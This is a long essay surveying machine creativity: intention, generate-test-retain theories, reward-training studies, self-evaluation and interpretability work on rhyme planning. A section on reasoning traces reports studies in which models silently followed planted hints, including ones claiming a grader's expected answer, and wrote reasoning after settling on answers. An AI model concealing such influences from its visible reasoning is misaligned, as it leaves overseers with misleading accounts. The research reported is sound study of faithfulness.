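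In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) build on the idea of tuning. They think that people who call a maker creative are inferring that it is organised in a way that lets it produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. Intention is good evidence of this ability, but so are repeated success, a sensible response to obstacles, and an explanation of the work afterwards. The visitor who spilled the paint couldn't do it again. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but she planned it and solved many smaller problems in writing it, so readers can infer that she could have written another.

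This explains the spilled paint at least as well as the intention requirement does, and it covers more cases. Its weak point is the claim that a black box would count as creative just for consistently producing masterpieces. The box might be printing someone else's unpublished poems, so an evaluator would still have to rule out copying.

When a model paints a picture from a user's prompt, some philosophers credit the intention to the user, the programmers and the people who chose the training data. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people could foresee the picture. That isn't quite enough, since a patron who commissions a portrait can't foresee it either and still gets no credit for painting it. But the comparison with a commission favours the machine, because critics credit painters who work to a brief with the choices it leaves open. The museum's agent made such choices when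 it devised the trail. Guckelsberger and colleagues could still point out that a painter has reasons for taking the job, such as paying the rent, while the agent may have none.

Finally, critics object that requiring intention excludes machines by definition. Whether it does depends on what "intentional" means. Many theorists take it to include consciousness, in which case no achievement could qualify a machine as creative unless someone first showed that it was conscious. Other philosophers count any suitably goal-directed system as an agent. Tom McClelland observes that a supporter of machine creativity loses nothing by choosing the second reading, so the two sides reach a stalemate.

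Pearson and colleagues avoid the stalemate by making intention optional, and they cite the growing use of the phrase "creative AI" in books and news up to 2022. This is weak evidence because, as they admit, some of those writers may have been denying that AI is creative. A 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi gives some support to the view that creativity requires intention. People rated artificial agents lower than humans on both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together.

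Pearson and colleagues also concede that AI lacks intentional agency, quoting a 2020 paper that found it implausible to attribute beliefs or desires to the AI of the time. AI agents now pursue a goal through tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and change their approach when a step fails. This behavior doesn't show that they have beliefs or desires, but it meets much of Zeng's operational definition.

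## The case that creativity means generating, testing and keeping what works

Requiring intention raises questions about beliefs and desires that nobody can settle by watching a program. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), looks for something easier to observe. In a June 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", he argued that genuine discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them, and keep the ones that work. He finds all three steps in evolution, the scientific method, planning and search.

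The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* recounts Sutton's joke about a reviewer who praises a paper as both novel and good, then adds that its good parts aren't novel and its novel parts aren't good. Sutton thinks this describes much of the output of models that only imitate examples. The output is good where it follows good examples, but it departs from them at random, so the new parts have no particular reason to be good. Such a model may still produce something valuable by chance, but it can't recognise it, and the novelty "flickers away and is lost". Sutton accepts that people often want imitation, since a summary shouldn't invent facts.

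### Campbell's theory and its critics

*The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) traces this idea to the philosopher Alexander Bain, who published a version in 1855, before Darwin published his theory of evolution. In 1960, Donald Campbell drew on Bain and several later writers for his own version, but didn't cite Darwin.

In Campbell's sense, an idea is "blind" to the extent that its maker doesn't know in advance whether it will work. This is different from being random, though Simonton admits he confused the two in earlier work. When James Watson used models to work out how the four bases of DNA fit together, he had four possible combinations and knew that one was right. He could try them in any order he liked, but each was still largely blind because it had only about a one-in-four chance of being right.

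Campbell never defined creativity or blindness exactly, so Simonton supplies a formula:

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how much the maker knew about its usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1.

| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
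| A lucky first guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle tinkering that leads nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An unusual idea, backed by a hunch, that mostly works | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| A valuable discovery made entirely by accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An idea can score highly only if *v* is low, meaning that its maker knew little in advance about whether it would work, so someone has to test it. Simonton concludes that creativity always requires blind variation followed by selection, but this follows only because his definition of creativity includes surprise, 1 − *v*. If creativity requires only novelty and value, an idea can be creative even if its maker was sure from the start that it would work. *Without Miracles*, a book about selection theories of knowledge, acknowledges that such a theory can look true by definition, but argues that it can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute.

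Gabora (2013) rejects the theory for a different reason. When Picasso sketched *Guernica*, each sketch affected how he judged the next, so the sketches never competed with one another as animals in a generation do. This is a good objection to a close parallel with natural selection, but a weaker one to the looser claim that artists try things and judge the results, since Picasso was judging his sketches all along.

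In *Towards Artificial Creativity*, Elton (1993) makes changing standards a requirement for creativity. He imagines that Bach was tone-deaf, worked out a theory of good music by testing listeners, and then composed by rolling dice within its rules. The music would be just as good, but Elton says this Bach would be a creative psychologist and not a creative composer, because he never judged a piece. The musician Brian Eno, by contrast, used unreliable equipment and chance procedures, and estimated that he made a hundred times as much music as he released. He had limited control over what his equipment generated, so his artistry lay largely in choosing what to keep.

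Elton applies the same test to programs. Philip Johnson-Laird's jazz program picks each note at random from those its rules allow. It doesn't respond to its own repetition, because Johnson-Laird did all the evaluation when he wrote and revised the rules. Elton rates AARON higher because it examines its drawing as it goes and decides what to add, although it keeps none of these judgments once the picture is finished. Colton said AARON had no appreciation because it couldn't choose among finished pictures. They were looking at different stages of the work, and a program can evaluate well at one stage and not at all at the other.

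### Can an imitator be new and good at once?

Sutton's choice between "novel" and "good" assumes that a model either copies its examples or departs from them at random. But a model can also learn the rule behind its examples. If it has learned how to add, it can give the sum of two twenty-digit numbers that nobody has added before. The answer is both new and right, and it doesn't come from chance, since the model would give the same answer if the software always chose the most probable token.

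Sutton could reply that this is like using the quadratic formula, which gives new answers without any creativity. That reply is convincing for addition but less so for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which Sutton counts as capable of true discovery. AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined, and it doesn't test its predictions against the actual proteins. If its predictions are discoveries, learning from examples can sometimes produce something both new and good. The "never both" claim is therefore too strong, but Sutton can still say that a model without evaluation can't identify which of its new outputs are good.

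Critics have also replied that a model that perfectly imitated the people who wrote its training text would have new ideas, because those people were often having new ideas as they wrote. This is true of a perfect imitator, but written work mostly records the ideas that survived. A mathematician publishes the proof that worked and leaves out the failed attempts, so a model trained on published proofs is trained on the results of testing much more than on the testing itself. It may learn to write as confidently as someone who has checked an idea, even when it hasn't checked the idea itself.

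The model's guesses are not blind, however. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, following Campbell, argues that informed guesses come from earlier trial and error. People did much of the trial and error behind a language model's guesses. A purely imitative model is therefore roughly like the jazz program, with millions of authors and editors in place of Johnson-Laird. It can produce good work, but they deserve much of the credit for evaluation.

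### Which systems the argument still covers

Sutton exempts some AI systems from the argument. Besides AlphaFold, these include the Go program AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Most of them get a clear signal about whether an attempt worked, such as whether a proof step is valid or a program passes its tests.

The list complicates the argument because it includes Claude Code, which is built on a language model. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* concludes that Sutton's three steps describe whole systems, and that a language model can supply the variation in a system that gets its evaluation elsewhere. This seems the best reading. The argument then still applies to models that have not been trained by reward, and to image generators that turn each prompt into one picture and stop.

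A current chatbot is harder to classify because the argument applies to some of its uses and not to others. Its developers trained it by reward, which involved evaluating its variations, and it may check a draft in its reasoning trace before answering. But if it writes a poem straight off, nothing evaluates that poem until the person who asked for it reads it. When the same model repairs a program and can run the tests, it can generate fixes, test them and keep what works.

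### Does training by reward extend what a model can do?

Training by reward follows Sutton's three steps, in that the model varies its answers, the answers are scored, and training retains what succeeded. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model reach solutions it couldn't reach before, or only makes it more likely to give solutions it already produced occasionally.

They usually measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt has a probability *q* of success, the chance of solving the problem in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. Suppose training improves a model on problem A but makes it give up an approach that occasionally solved problem B:

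| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with rewards solved more problems than their base models (the same models before that training) when given one attempt at each problem, but fewer when given many. This pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256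 attempts.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They also found that training on a stronger model's written solutions could enable a model to solve problems that its base model could not.

The usual training method helps explain the result. It scores each attempt as (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, those two score 1.73 each and the other six −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) adds that training on problems the model often solves can make it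 worse at those it rarely solves.

Partial credit can help a model learn to solve problems that it never solves at first. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles adapted from the game Manufactoria, in which a model must write a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it in training. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed, before switching to a reward for complete solutions only. Its success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more training steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles.

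This is good evidence that reward can lead a model to solutions it could not practically have reached before. It doesn't show that the base model had no chance at all, because a success rate of one in 40,000 could easily produce no successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. Training also involved far more search than the original test, with about 346,000 attempts over those 450 steps at the study's default settings. But the amount of search can't be the whole explanation, because training stalled without partial credit. Even partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles.

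A teacher can also help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it by reward. They did this three times for each of five models. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied only a few solutions, but they were for the kind of problem the model couldn't solve. The result shows that reward can strengthen a new approach once the model has seen it, but not that the model would have found the approach through reward alone.

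*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reward training. The study taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic with disguised numbers, where some problems suit working forwards from the start and others backwards from the result. After reward training on longer problems, models that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60 per cent, and those that knew only the backward method at about 50. Models that knew both reached at least 95 per cent, mainly by learning when to use each. None of the models invented a method. However, the model was small and its reward gave no partial credit.

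The broadest recent test also favours the sceptics. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published reward-trained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, with the models they came from. All the original models already wrote reasoning traces. Yang divided each change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

- **Finishing:** answering before the token limit.
- **Reliability:** being right more often among finished answers.
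- **Reach:** solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus any losses of the same kind.

When the token limit was tight, 82 per cent of the change came from finishing answers within it, and the original models closed most of that gap when they got more tokens. Solving problems beyond the original models' reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5 per cent of these apparent gains held up. A problem counted as out of reach after eight failed attempts, a low bar that makes the small result more convincing. But these are average effects of existing training methods, so they don't contradict the Manufactoria experiment, which used a special reward on one family of puzzles.

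### Combining skills and changing approach

Counting solved problems may miss new combinations of old skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* Reward-trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and puzzles whose solutions had structures they hadn't met in training. Sun and colleagues found something similar when models wrote simulations of bouncing balls. After practising skills such as simulating gravity and simulating moving containers separately, a model solved 60 to 70 per cent of some problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before training.

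Results in mathematics were weaker. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built tests around Boden's three kinds of creativity. Reward training helped with harder versions of familiar problems, did little for problems that combined skills, and did almost nothing for those that needed a different approach. Combining skills may be harder in mathematics because it can require a new line of reasoning, whereas a programmer can join two pieces of a simulation without one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that practising skills separately may not be enough to learn to combine them, whereas practising them in combination also improves the separate skills.

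The tests of whether a model can find a different approach relate only loosely to Boden's transformational creativity. In one example, a model trained to count words case by case must count the words of length *n* from a three-letter alphabet, with no letter appearing more than *n* − 1 times. The short solution is to count every word and subtract the three that repeat a single letter throughout, which gives 3ⁿ − 3. This is a standard technique that almost certainly appears in the model's training data, so using it would hardly transform mathematics, though failing to use it does show inflexibility.

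The experiments suggest that ordinary reward training mostly selects from what a model can already do, and that partial credit, a teacher or practice at combining skills can sometimes extend its abilities. They don't establish whether this holds for the largest models, which are much bigger than any the researchers trained.

The sceptical result is also weaker evidence against creativity than it seems. If a base model finds a good solution once in a thousand attempts and can't recognise it, Sutton would say it hasn't discovered anything. Training that picks out that solution and makes it dependable is selective retention, one of the three steps, just as natural selection preserves mutations it didn't create. The fall in pass@256 is a more serious problem for Sutton's hope of continuing discovery, because a system that keeps only its current successes may lose the variety it needs for later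 ones.

### How well models judge their own work

Pass@*k* assumes a perfect evaluator, since it counts a problem as solved even if the model cannot identify which of its attempts was right. Yue and colleagues found that the single-attempt accuracy of reward-trained models was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. A model that could reliably identify its own correct answers could therefore solve many more problems just by making more attempts.

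Models from 2025 often failed to keep what worked and discard what didn't. The OMEGA study found that they frequently reached the right solution early, spent many more tokens checking it, and sometimes abandoned it for a wrong one. In the Manufactoria experiments, a model that was shown the tests its program had failed often stuck to the same wrong program. Words that look like self-criticism are also weak evidence of it. Yang found that reward training halved an 8-billion-parameter model's use of words such as "wait" and "actually", while its accuracy stayed the same on problems it finished both before and after training.

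Stories and poems are harder to judge because there is no correct answer to recognise. The judge model that Tutone and colleagues tested gave almost every story top marks for creativity, so a writing system that relied on it to pick its best draft would be choosing more or less at random. It scored the AI stories slightly higher, which could reflect a preference for machine-written prose, but such a small gap at the top of the scale is weak evidence of one. To test whether a model favours its own style, researchers would need a model that uses the whole scale, and would need to have it judge its own stories alongside others that readers had rated equally creative.

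Self-criticism depends on the same judgment. If a model rates ornate prose more highly than readers do, each round of revision may make a story more ornate, and the model will rate each version as better than the last. Experts could test this by rating the first draft, a version revised after self-criticism, and a version revised without it, in random order and without knowing which is which. The third version is needed because extra time alone might improve a second attempt.

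### When something else does the judging

A person can rely on an outside evaluator and still be creative. Simonton counts testing an idea against the world and testing it in one's head as two forms of the same process, and a chemist who runs an experiment gets no less credit because the result comes from nature. Sutton likewise accepts a human choice, a checkmate or a valid proof as evaluation. But if a program only generates and a person evaluates, Elton attributes any creativity to the two together.

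A system's self-assessment matters only for questions the outside evaluator leaves undecided. A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, so the system's own opinion adds nothing on that point. But the checker doesn't determine which theorem to attempt, which failed proof to develop or which result is worth showing to anyone, and a system that makes those choices well is exercising its own judgment. An engineer who writes a test suite sets the standard, but an agent that adds a test for a case nobody mentioned and finds a fault has contributed to the evaluation. If a person looks through fifty generated pictures and keeps one, the person has supplied the appreciation that Colton's tripod requires, and the model gets credit only for the variety.

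Suppose two systems prove the same theorem using the same checker. The first submits random alterations of known proofs and succeeds on its 10,000th attempt. The second succeeds on its twelfth, after revising each attempt based on why the previous one failed. Both follow Sutton's three steps, so both have made a discovery. The second has the better claim to creativity because it used its own judgment to rule out many of the bad attempts that the first left to the checker to reject. The finished proofs could be identical, so an evaluator would need the record of failed attempts to tell the systems apart.

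## Can the process be seen, and does seeing it improve the verdict?

A record of failed attempts helps an evaluator only if it matches what the program did. Researchers learned to worry about this from AM, the mathematics program that Douglas Lenat presented in his 1976 thesis and that Colton and colleagues later compared with HR. AM started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for developing them, and it reached the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. By Lenat's account, AM did whichever task on its list had the highest score, so the credit for its discoveries seemed to belong to the rules, which he printed in English.

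Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that the techniques of Lenat's program AM remained obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat hadn't published the code, so they had to compare his descriptions and guess at the rest. Lenat replied that many of their guesses were right. The 243 rules in his thesis, for instance, corresponded to about 150 in the program, some of them very large. He maintained that the task list worked as he had described. But he and a colleague admitted that the code behind vague phrases such as "not often" contained a lot of knowledge about how to find interesting mathematics. Anyone who took the English rules at face value would have credited AM with some of what Lenat had programmed into it. Ritchie later recalled that a program built to reach particular concepts from a few primitives would still be interesting, though perhaps less creative.

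Even Lenat may not have known why AM worked. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three successive explanations from Lenat and his co-authors. They first credited the rules, then the close fit between mathematics and the programming language Lisp, and finally blamed AM's eventual failure on its lack of general knowledge about the world. Nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations. Dietterich suspected that AM's methods for building concepts led to so many interesting ones that even a blind search would have found them. A student named Weimin Shen had already rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force.

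AM's code turned up in a Stanford archive in November 2023. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files until Lenat's death. Researchers can now check Lenat's thesis against the program, but reading the code won't by itself explain why AM succeeded. Similarly, developers of language models have every number in the network but can't tell from those numbers how it arrived at a metaphor. To investigate, they can ask the model, read its reasoning trace or study its internal computations.

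### Asking the system

Software should be better than people at explaining its work, because it can store an exact record. Charnley and colleagues point out that an evolutionary art program could list every ancestor of a finished picture. The record is less complete if the program used something that has since changed, such as a news site.

A language model doesn't use such a record when it explains itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, as taught in school. But internally, one part of the model had estimated the sum, another had worked out the last digit, and the model had combined the two results. It had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, separately from learning to add.

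Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, suggest questions that an interrogator could put to an art program. They follow Douglas Hofstadter, who thought that deep enough questioning probes a system's mechanisms as well as its behaviour. Some of the questions are tasks, such as "Draw something warm", and others ask for an explanation, such as why the program considers one painting its best. The tasks are more useful for judging a language model, because the questioner can check the result. A model can fluently explain why it chose a painting as its best even if that explanation is unrelated to how it made the choice.

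### Reading the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is more promising because the model can use it to reach the answer. Researchers test such traces by planting something that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model acknowledged in its reasoning trace that it had relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

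The table covers five of the hints. The sixth, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to be useful.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
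| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgment, the models' rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference.

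The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any trace that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude judged whether the answer depended on it. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion, presents its answer as independent work and then reaches the professor's conclusion could pass the first check and fail the second. The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by phrase search, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh by Claude's judgment, at 68.3 per cent.

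The wording of the hints probably matters too. In a 2025 study that Young follows, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the higher figure may be due to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. So no single figure can measure how reliable reasoning traces are in general.

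The final answers revealed much less than the traces. In a rougher count based on keywords, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 per cent of traces and no answers. An evaluator who reads only the final answers would miss most of these influences.

These experiments used exam questions, and creative work may be harder. An evaluator judging a poem wants to know whether the model borrowed its central image. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A borrowed image is a helpful hint, so if models treat poems the same way, they will seldom mention what they borrowed. An image absorbed in training may be even harder to trace, because it doesn't appear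 in the prompt.

A trace can also suggest that a model deliberated more than it did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that used probes of internal activity to detect models settling on an answer early and then continuing to write out reasoning. A model may write a trace comparing ten titles for a story after it has already chosen one, so the trace is weak evidence of the self-assessment that Colton and Gaut look for.

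Records of an agent's actions are much safer to rely on than the agent's own account. When an agent submits twelve proofs to a checker, the checker can log each submission and its result, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the agent about either. The log shows that the sixth attempt differed from the fifth, though only the agent's own text may explain why it changed its approach.

### Planning a rhyme

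Researchers can also look inside the model. In one method, they train a second, simpler network to reproduce the model's computations using "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable ideas such as rabbits or the colour green. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature while the model writes and see what changes.

Anthropic researchers examined Claude's internal features as it completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line, although the researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the feature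 for words that rhyme with "it", the model wrote "jaguar".

In a further test on 25 poems, the researchers inserted a feature for a word of their choice, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The model also changed the earlier words in the line to lead up to the inserted one. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

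Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out two limits of the original research. The researchers reported finding features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The other poems may have involved no planning, or the tool may have missed it. The researchers also didn't state how strongly they had to push the features.

Later work, *What's the plan?* (2026), distinguishes forward planning, in which a model forms a representation of the target word in advance, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. The paper presents evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Finding information about a rhyme inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds a strict test for whether the model uses the information at a given point. Researchers replace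 the model's internal state at that point with the state from a poem that sets up a different rhyme, then check whether the line ends on the new rhyme.

The evidence for backward planning is weaker. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme features altered the final rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But when the researchers removed the last word of each line, the words written under the new plan led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. With the new plan switched off, the models often returned to the original rhyme, even when completing lines written under the new plan. These models seem to have represented a target rhyme without adapting much of the line to it.

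Jacopin looked for planning in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and found none at the line break. Inserting a word's feature there made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin's method tends to find features that produce a word immediately, so it could have missed a plan stored in other features. Jacopin therefore also replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence against a usable plan at that point in the models tested. It doesn't contradict the finding about Claude, a much larger model, but it means an evaluator can't assume that a model plans just because it rhymes.

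The rabbit experiment is still some of the best evidence on whether a language model works towards a goal. Researchers could check DARCI's goal-directedness by changing its target concept and seeing whether its choice of pictures changed to match, and the rabbit experiment makes the same kind of check inside Claude. It also fits Green and colleagues' requirement that a goal constrain the search for ideas. It rules out the claim that the model never looks beyond the next word.

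But the target was one word, a few words ahead, and the goal of rhyming came from the request for a rhyming couplet. Nothing in the experiment shows that Claude wanted to write about rabbits, had a view of the finished couplet or would have thrown away a bad one. Philosophers who think intention requires beliefs and desires can accept every result and still deny that the model intended anything, while those who require only goal-directed behaviour should count this as a small, clear case of intention.

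### The Lovelace test

In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test, which treats inexplicability as a sign of creativity. They were responding to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine originates nothing. A system passes if its designers can't explain how it produced an output, even using everything they know about the system. The system must also be able to repeat the process, which excludes lucky hardware faults.

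The reasoning behind the Lovelace test is sensible, since designers who can trace an idea back to something they put in have a claim to the credit for it. But Colton's approach encourages developers to build software that can account for its decisions. The two approaches conflict in the case of The Painting Fool, whose moods at the Paris exhibition came from newspaper articles. The program began each day with an article that depended on the time, used phrases from it to find the next one, and averaged the tone of the last ten. Within ten minutes it could move from the war in Syria to football, and its makers couldn't predict where it would go. It could always cite the articles responsible, however, so Colton, Cook and colleagues call the method "accountably unpredictable" in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*. That accountability is enough to make the program fail the Lovelace test.

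Neural networks make it hard to say what the test requires. Developers can repeat all the arithmetic behind a language model's output, but they usually can't say why the model produced one image rather than another. If repeating the arithmetic counts as an explanation, no ordinary program can pass. If an explanation has to say why the model produced that image, most of what a model writes passes, including clichés and wrong sums, because the test doesn't separately require novelty or value.

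The verdict also depends on when it is made. Nobody could explain the "rabbit" line until researchers looked inside the model, and now they can explain part of it, but the couplet was no more creative before they looked. A developer could even improve a system's chances of a favorable verdict by understanding it less. Credit depends on whether the designers supplied the idea, and their failure to explain an output is weak evidence that they didn't.

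### What judges do with information about the process

Ritchie wanted to leave the process out of the evaluation, partly because judges can't observe it in people. Evaluators who have information about a program's process must consider how knowing it affects the judges. Pease and Colton repeat Boden's anecdotes about critics who admired a work and took back their praise when they learned that a machine had made it.

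Controlled experiments have found the same prejudice. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated paintings randomly labeled "human-created" or "AI-created". People liked the paintings more, and rated them as more beautiful, profound and valuable, when the label credited a human. Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues (2018) found a similar bias against art by drawing robots, but people could overcome it when they saw the robots at work.

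Watching a robot draw gives people information about its process, but it also shows them a moving machine that resembles an artist. Either could explain the higher ratings. The Painting Fool's portraits raise the same problem. The program worked out a sketch in a few seconds, then showed a hand holding a pencil, brush or pastel making marks on the screen for two to ten minutes. The marks did build up the picture, but the hand was for show, and sitters could learn little from its pace about how the program had made its decisions.

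Knowing that a machine made something can also lead people to rate it higher. In December 2013, ANGELINA's developers entered two games designed by the program in Ludum Dare, a contest in which entrants rate each other's work. They said that software had made *To That Sect*, and included the program's commentary and an account of the research. They entered *Stretch Bouquet Point* without mentioning software, and edited the commentary to match. The table gives each game's place among 780 entries, where 1 is best.

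| Category | *To That Sect* (disclosed) | *Stretch Bouquet Point* (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 500 | 551 |
| Fun | 515 | 543 |
| Theme | 533 | 545 |
| Graphics | 441 | 520 |
| Innovation | 282 | 525 |
| Audio | 211 | 444 |
| Mood | 180 | 479 |
| Humour | 403 | 318 |

Colton and colleagues saw nothing particularly innovative in *To That Sect* and concluded that reviewers had given the game credit for the novelty of ANGELINA. The placings are poor evidence for this because the two games were different and *To That Sect* had 70 raters to the other game's 26, partly because ANGELINA's followers had promoted it. The reviewers' comments are better evidence. One reviewer wrote that creating a program to create a game earned "a lot of points for innovation", although the developers had asked people to rate the game like any other entry.

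The disclosure may have hurt the game in other ways. A reviewer complained that *To That Sect* needed shooting and a clear target. *LITH*, a human-designed game with similar rules, got no criticism of them and came 95th overall. The two games differed in other respects, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers accept design choices from a person that they would criticize in a machine's game.

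Explanations may also lower a program's standing. Colton and colleagues observe that people enjoy unexpected behaviour in software until they learn that a random number generator caused it. They also note that people tend to imagine a missing story about a human artist, often a romantic one, but have little to imagine about a program, so they think experiments that hide the maker may make people value computer art less in the long run. They give no measurements to support this.

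Whether these effects count as bias depends on what the judges are rating. Colton and colleagues compare human and computer poems to teardrops and acid drops, which look alike but affect people differently. A reader who wants contact with another person has a good reason to value a human poem more than an identical one by a program. But that reason is about the reader's experience, not the program's creativity. Judges can't tell from the label "AI-created" whether the program copied its work, made one attempt or discarded many. If their creativity ratings fall after they read the label, that mostly reflects what they already believed, as in Colton's vicious circle of disbelief and low ratings.

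A detailed explanation can give judges relevant facts, but they may respond to it whether or not it is true. In the collage experiment that Hennessey and colleagues describe, telling judges the makers' ages raised creativity ratings, whether the ages were real or false. Researchers could test explanations the same way, by giving some judges the true account of how a picture was made and others the account of a different picture. If both accounts raise ratings equally, the judges are responding simply to having an explanation.

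Evaluators can separate these effects by asking judges to rate the work twice, first with no information about the maker and then after seeing a log that someone has checked against the program's runs. For the two systems that proved the same theorem, one by random attempts and the other by learning from its failures, the first ratings should be equal. Any difference in the second ratings would come from the log, which other researchers could also check.

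## Comparing what a model writes with what it was trained on

A log of a system's attempts can show how it arrived at a poem or a proof, but not whether the central idea was already in its training data. Almost every sentence rearranges old words, so the common criticism that language models merely recombine what they have read is, taken literally, true of everyone. To test this criticism, an evaluator has to specify how large the reused parts are (the unit) and what the writer did to put them together (the rule for joining).

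| Unit | Something two texts could share | Does sharing it suggest copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "Sleep" | No |
| Long phrase | Shakespeare's line about the ravelled sleeve, word for word | Almost always |
| Image | Sleep as someone mending a worn garment | Possibly |
| Plot | A slow animal wins a race because a fast one stops to rest | Yes, when it is this specific |
| Proof technique | Counting every case and subtracting the exceptions | No, since mathematicians learn it as students |

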